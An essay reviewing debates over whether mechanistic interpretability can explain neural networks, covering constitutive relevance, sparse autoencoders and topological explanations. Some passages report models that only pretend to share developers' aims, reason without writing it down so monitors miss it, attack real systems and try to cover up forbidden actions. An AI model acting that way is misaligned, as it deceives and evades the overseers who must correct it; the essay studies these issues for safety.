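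In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field to find out whether understanding models makes them safer. They agree with part of Kästner and Crook's argument, since they hold that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. But they find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures. They also list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem, so they do not treat the second premise as established.

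The survey describes six research orientations, each with its own trade-offs. Two of them are the ambitious pursuit of complete understanding and the pragmatic pursuit of safety tasks. Barez and colleagues also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. This danger was small with CLIP, because anyone could check the explanation by sticking a label on an apple. It would be much greater if a developer relied on a partial explanation to claim that a model was not deceptive.

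### Keeping pace with development

Even supporters of the approach may doubt that researchers can explain large models as quickly as companies build them. Kästner and Crook reply that the effort may be worthwhile if there is no other way to use AI safely where the stakes are high. They also expect findings about one model to carry over to others. Developers increasingly use similar architectures, and the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have argued that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar ways of working.

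Kästner and Crook add that slowness could be an advantage, because requiring some mechanistic explanation before AI is used in high-stakes settings would give slow political processes time to react. This could be a good policy, but it depends on governments being willing to make companies wait. Otherwise companies will release models that nobody has explained. The hope that findings will carry over also looks doubtful for now, because Nanda and colleagues report that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter in today's models.

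Anthropic has also changed its approach. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that in April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This is very close to what Kästner and Crook mean by a holistic explanation. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

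Lindsey's reasons for the change still support looking inside models. Developers can often catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says these are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

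Both laboratories therefore still act on the belief that understanding a model's internals makes the model safer, but they expect less from trying to explain everything. Anthropic's decision is the weaker evidence against holistic explanation because it partly reflects urgency. A team that needs results within 18 months has reason to put aside a much longer project, even if it would eventually succeed. The technical obstacles that Nanda and colleagues describe are more direct evidence against the claim that coordinated inquiry can explain a large model as a whole.

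## Whether neural networks are mechanisms, and how the paper was received

Even with unlimited time and money, researchers could fail to explain a network if it had no mechanism people can describe. Three of the six objections Kästner and Crook consider raise this possibility.

### Concepts, brains and parts

One worry is that people lack the concepts to describe what a network has learned. We may have no words for the patterns it relies on in its data, or for how it processes them. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists form new concepts all the time. The Distill team borrowed the idea of a motif, a pattern that recurs across a network, from systems biology and applied it to families such as the curve detectors. Researchers can also invent concepts when there are none to borrow. Kästner and Crook see little reason to think that trained models contain structure that nobody could grasp, though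 they concede that much depends on what "grasp" means.

The history of biology shows that people can extend their concepts, but it mainly records the cases in which they succeeded. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, present the same assumption as a conjecture, and "conjecture" seems the right word. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises to new data instead of memorising examples. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the principle is false. The curve detectors are weak evidence for the principle, because people already had a concept of curves.

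Another objection is that neuroscientists still have no comprehensive mechanistic account of the brain after decades of work, so their strategies may do no better with AI. Kästner and Crook answer that a network is much easier to study than a brain. Its developers know its architecture, its training data and every weight, and they can carry out any experiment with complete precision. They can also build networks that are easier to explain, for instance by using linear operations wherever this barely reduces performance. Cammarata's altered version of InceptionV1, for example, has a far more interpretable last layer.

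A network remains opaque even to a team with access to its weights, but the team can test and discard a wrong hypothesis in an afternoon, whereas a neuroscientist might need a year. Outsiders often cannot see the weights of commercial models and so cannot test hypotheses this quickly.

The remaining objection is that networks resist decomposition. If every unit takes part in everything the network does, no part has its own function. Kästner and Crook grant that functions may not line up with neurons or layers, but their broad notion of a component does not require them to. They treat decomposability as a matter of degree. A desktop computer is highly decomposable because its owner can replace the screen without affecting the processor. In systems at the other extreme, a change to any part alters what all the others do. Kästner and Crook say that only a serious attempt at mechanistic interpretability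 can show where a particular network falls between these extremes. They add, citing Zednik, that new methods keep extending the range of systems that researchers can usefully decompose.

This is sensible, but it makes failure hard to recognise. When a team cannot decompose a network, the network may be unsuitable or the team may need a better method, and Kästner and Crook do not say what result would count against their case. A reasonable sign of trouble would be a network whose explanation needed many more parts for every small gain in accuracy.

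Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that large models frequently behave as non-decomposable systems, because each component's behaviour depends on so many interactions that the combinations become unmanageable. Success with toy models therefore does not guarantee success with large ones. He recommends adding topological explanations, which appeal to the overall pattern of a network's connections or the shape of its data.

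He takes a simple example from Olah. Suppose that points on a line belong to class A if they lie between −1/3 and 1/3, and to class B if they lie between −1 and −2/3 or between 2/3 and 1. A network with one unit in each hidden layer and a smooth activation function that always rises can stretch or squeeze the line but cannot fold it. Class A therefore stays between the two halves of class B, and no single cut-off separates them. With two units in a hidden layer, the network can bend the line into a curve on a plane, where a straight boundary can separate the classes. This explains why the smaller network fails whatever its weights are, so there is no need to trace them.

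The example is convincing, but it concerns what an architecture can do, whereas Kästner and Crook want to explain what training has produced. For trained networks, Rabiza admits that much of the evidence is only correlational, though one of his better cases includes an experiment. Researchers had found that the first-layer filters of image classifiers tend to form a loop of edge detectors, each at a slightly different angle from the last. They fixed one network's first layer to an ideal loop and trained the network on handwritten digits. It then recognised digits in photographs of house numbers much better than networks with random or ordinary learned filters did. But a mechanist could equally describe the loop as a family of components. Rabiza himself regards the two kinds of explanation as complementary, so his disagreement is about how much mechanistic explanation can cover.

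### Mechanisms without hardware

Rabiza's earlier *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* defends a view close to Kästner and Crook's and considers how an orthodox mechanist might object. Craver requires a complete mechanistic explanation to specify every causally relevant part and operation. But a neural network is a mathematical object, and most computers that run one have no physical node for each neuron. They store the weights as tables of numbers and use the same circuits to compute many neurons in turn. An account of the network therefore seems to describe an abstract computation and leave out the physical machine.

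Rabiza replies that such an account can be a mechanism sketch, a description that deliberately leaves out some of a mechanism's structure. The sketch still constrains the hardware, because any machine that runs the network must be able to carry out its algorithm. He thinks the missing details rarely matter to someone who wants to know why a decision succeeded or failed. They do matter when speed is critical, as when a self-driving car's processor is too slow for its image recognition.

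This reply may concede too much. A sketch needs filling in, but describing the chip would not improve the account of curve detection, since InceptionV1 detects curves in the same way on any machine that does the arithmetic correctly. Craver's own standard suggests a stronger answer. He requires good explanations of this kind to describe "all and only" what is relevant to the phenomenon (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*). If the chip makes no difference to which images excite a neuron, an explanation can omit it without being incomplete, though an explanation of how a car brakes in time should include the processor's speed.

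Rabiza also argues that networks are functional mechanisms, meaning mechanisms with a purpose. A computing system's purpose is to transform inputs into outputs according to a rule, and it can do this in any suitable material. Rabiza follows the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini in pointing to the Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a device that reads and writes on a tape. The functions and organisation of its parts explain its computations even if nobody builds it.

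The Turing machine is a good example of an explanation by parts that needs no physical detail, but it does little to support claims about the parts that interest Kästner and Crook. Any program has the purpose of computing, even one that only looks up a stored answer for each input. That purpose belongs to the whole system, not to a neuron in layer 3b, so researchers need separate evidence that the neuron's function is to detect curves.

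Rabiza ultimately relies on the more modest claim that decomposition, localisation and recomposition can help people understand neural networks, whatever the networks really are. Kästner and Crook's advice to researchers requires only this claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a stronger one, because they insist on explanations in terms of real, physical entities while also describing neural networks as inherently abstract. It is hard to see how both positions can be right without something like Rabiza's replies.

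### Which parts count as components

Kästner and Crook give no general test for whether a structure serves a specific function and so counts as a component. Mechanists call this the problem of constitutive relevance, which is how to distinguish a mechanism's working components from mere parts and side effects. For example, blood flow in the brain changes when someone performs a mental task. Craver says this change is not part of the mechanism for the task, because a person can still perform the task if experimenters prevent the change.

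In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part's activity is relevant to what the whole does. It is relevant if experimenters can change the whole's behaviour by changing the part, and can change the part by changing the whole's behaviour. It is irrelevant if they can do neither.

The test can be applied to InceptionV1, though this example comes from neither Craver nor Kästner and Crook. Suppose the behaviour of the whole is labelling photographs of clocks, and the part is 3b:379, the curve-detecting neuron that the Distill team studied most closely. For the bottom-up half of the test, experimenters show the network clocks, hold the neuron's output at zero and see whether the labels change. They can also force its output up and see whether "clock" becomes more likely. For the top-down half, they get the network to label clocks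 by showing it photographs of them, and see whether the neuron fires more than when the network labels bookcases.

The top-down half would probably succeed, since many of the images that most excited this neuron were of clocks. The Distill team did not try the bottom-up half, which could fail even if the neuron normally contributes, because the other curve detectors might make up for its loss. If it did fail, Craver's test would be inconclusive, with only one half succeeding. But in the case of blood flow, he treats failure of the bottom-up half as enough to exclude a part. By that reasoning, 3b:379 would not be a component.

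The top-down half also has a deeper problem, because Craver requires ideal interventions, in which experimenters affect the part only by changing the whole. But labelling a photograph consists of the activity of neurons. A new photograph changes the pixels, which change the neurons, which change the label. Experimenters cannot change the labelling first and let the change pass down to 3b:379. Baumgartner and Casini argue that the same is true of any phenomenon and its components, and that the test therefore requires impossible interventions.

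Kästner and Andersen (2018), in *Intervening into mechanisms*, had already reviewed such difficulties. They point out that interventions of this kind are suited to uncovering causal relations, so using them to define the relation between parts and wholes raises problems. Kästner therefore knew the difficulty well, although the paper with Crook does not discuss it.

*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* objects that the criticism must be wrong because scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time. But scientists who say they are manipulating a whole may be doing something simpler, as in the clock example, where they just change the input.

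Craver and his co-authors revised the test along these lines in 2021, in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*. They now describe a phenomenon by its input and output, and hold that a component is whatever lies causally between the two. To show that 3b:379 is a component, experimenters would have to find that:

- the neuron fires when the network sees a clock and labels it correctly;
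- suppressing the neuron changes or prevents the label;
- stimulating the neuron produces the label;
- the levels of activity in these experiments overlap with those that clocks normally cause.

The last condition is a useful safeguard because the team's drawn curves could push curve neurons far above their average activity. An experiment that set a neuron to such values would be poor evidence about how the network processes photographs.

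Baumgartner and Casini object that these experiments can show that a part is a component but never that it isn't. Craver and his co-authors themselves accept that a component can fail such an experiment. For example, removing one kidney does not stop the body regulating the concentration of its blood plasma, because the other kidney compensates. Baumgartner and Casini also object that the revision makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, similarly argues that the revision reduces the relation between a mechanism and its components to causal mediation.

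Interpretability researchers can probably accept that reduction, since they want to know which changes inside a network affect its output. The lack of a test for irrelevance is more serious. Almost every neuron in InceptionV1 lies between the pixels and the labels, and most probably make at least a tiny difference to some output. If causal betweenness were enough, nearly the whole network would belong to the mechanism for labelling clocks. Researchers have to decide how large a difference a component must make, and Kästner and Crook offer no threshold. They could say that the threshold depends on what someone wants to know, but then two teams with different interests could list different components and both be right.

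### Whether there is one correct decomposition

The same issue arises when researchers look for components larger or smaller than a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, explain this as a way for a model to encode more features than it has neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these features.

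A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train on the activity of one layer. It converts the layer's activations, x, into a longer list of numbers, f, and then uses f to compute x̂, an approximation of x. In a common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most of the numbers in f to zero for any one input. Each number measures the strength of one feature, meaning a direction in the layer's activity.

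Rabiza describes how Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on a small language model in 2023. From a layer of 512 neurons they obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A blinded human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the researchers choose how many features the autoencoder will have. A larger number brings out finer distinctions, so a feature for legal language might split into one for contracts and one for court judgments. Researchers call this feature splitting, and they have no principled way to decide which version is right.

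Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that this is a problem only if there is one correct decomposition. They see that assumption in much of the field's language, such as one review's phrase "ground truth network features". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only correct way to divide up an organism. Williams and colleagues therefore favour explanatory pluralism, in which researchers judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose.

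The comparison with biology does not quite fit feature splitting. Biologists can accept both organs and molecules because the molecules are parts of the organs. A feature for contracts is a narrower category than a feature for legal language, not a part of it as a rod is part of the retina, and the two autoencoders give rival descriptions of the same layer. The practical criterion is more helpful because it can favour one of these descriptions. If changing the contracts feature affects only what the model writes about contracts, that is a good reason to prefer the finer description.

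A similar question arises with the curve detectors, because whether InceptionV1 seems to have a separate component for double curves depends partly on how sparse Gorton made the autoencoder's description.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network's internal computations contain a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour for researchers to find, which they call its "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. An explanation could therefore predict every output correctly and still be unfaithful, which is also the worry with the hand-built curve network.

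However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on people's aims and assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder already assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore agree with Williams and colleagues that different descriptions can suit different purposes. They disagree about whether a description is good because it matches what the network does or because of what people can do with it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) recommends pursuing both ideas. It suggests stricter causal criteria and explicit practical goals, and encourages researchers to consider whether their explanations are unique.

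Kästner and Crook define EREs relative to a person's interests, which suits pluralism, but they also want a holistic explanation to capture a model's entire functional structure, as if there were only one. Their requirement that patterns be robust could help identify components. There is more reason to count a feature as a component if several methods find it at many settings than if it appears only in an autoencoder of a particular size.

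### How others have used the paper

Other writers have mostly built on the paper or borrowed from it. Rabiza adopts its notion of EREs, its strategies of discovery and its main example. He adds the study of the language model and the defence against orthodox mechanists. He also argues that nested levels let researchers explain the same network in detail to developers and more simply to users. This would bring mechanistic interpretability closer to the divide-and-conquer strategy in taking account of who needs an explanation.

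Williams and colleagues cite the paper for the claims that explaining AI to theorists takes a coordinated, iterative research strategy and that researchers in the field seek mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. They also argue that the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research is misleading, because careful behavioural experiments can reveal what needs explaining and which mechanisms are plausible. Kästner and Crook allow XAI methods a supporting role in mechanistic research, but they say much less about what studying behaviour can contribute.

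Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who survey the field's techniques, adopt Kästner and Crook's contrast between mechanistic interpretability and divide-and-conquer XAI, but not their definition. They define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. This definition does not mention coordination, so a single successful study would satisfy it. They also observe that most current research addresses only fragments of the task and falls short of a holistic understanding.

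Ayonrinde and Jaburi only cite the paper among works on the philosophy of the field. They define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation researchers produce, whereas Kästner and Crook define it by how researchers work. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, an explanation must be causal and falsifiable, refer to real entities, and apply to the model itself rather than to a larger system that contains it. The last condition excludes much of what people now use, such as agents that combine a model with tools and other software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that explaining a model may not be enough to explain such a system. This is also a difficulty for Kästner and Crook's argument, since they want to make AI systems safe.

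Direct criticism of the paper is scarce. Rabiza comes closest in work on topology, naming Kästner and Crook among those who interpret XAI mechanistically and arguing that purely mechanistic approaches are unlikely to deal with every kind of opacity. Kästner and Crook had already said that mechanistic interpretability is no panacea.

Researchers at AI companies also show little sign of having taken up the paper. They needed it less than philosophers did, because Olah and his colleagues were already comparing their work to biology in 2020. Hendrycks and Hiscott attack the field in general, and the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their aims because of their own results and priorities.
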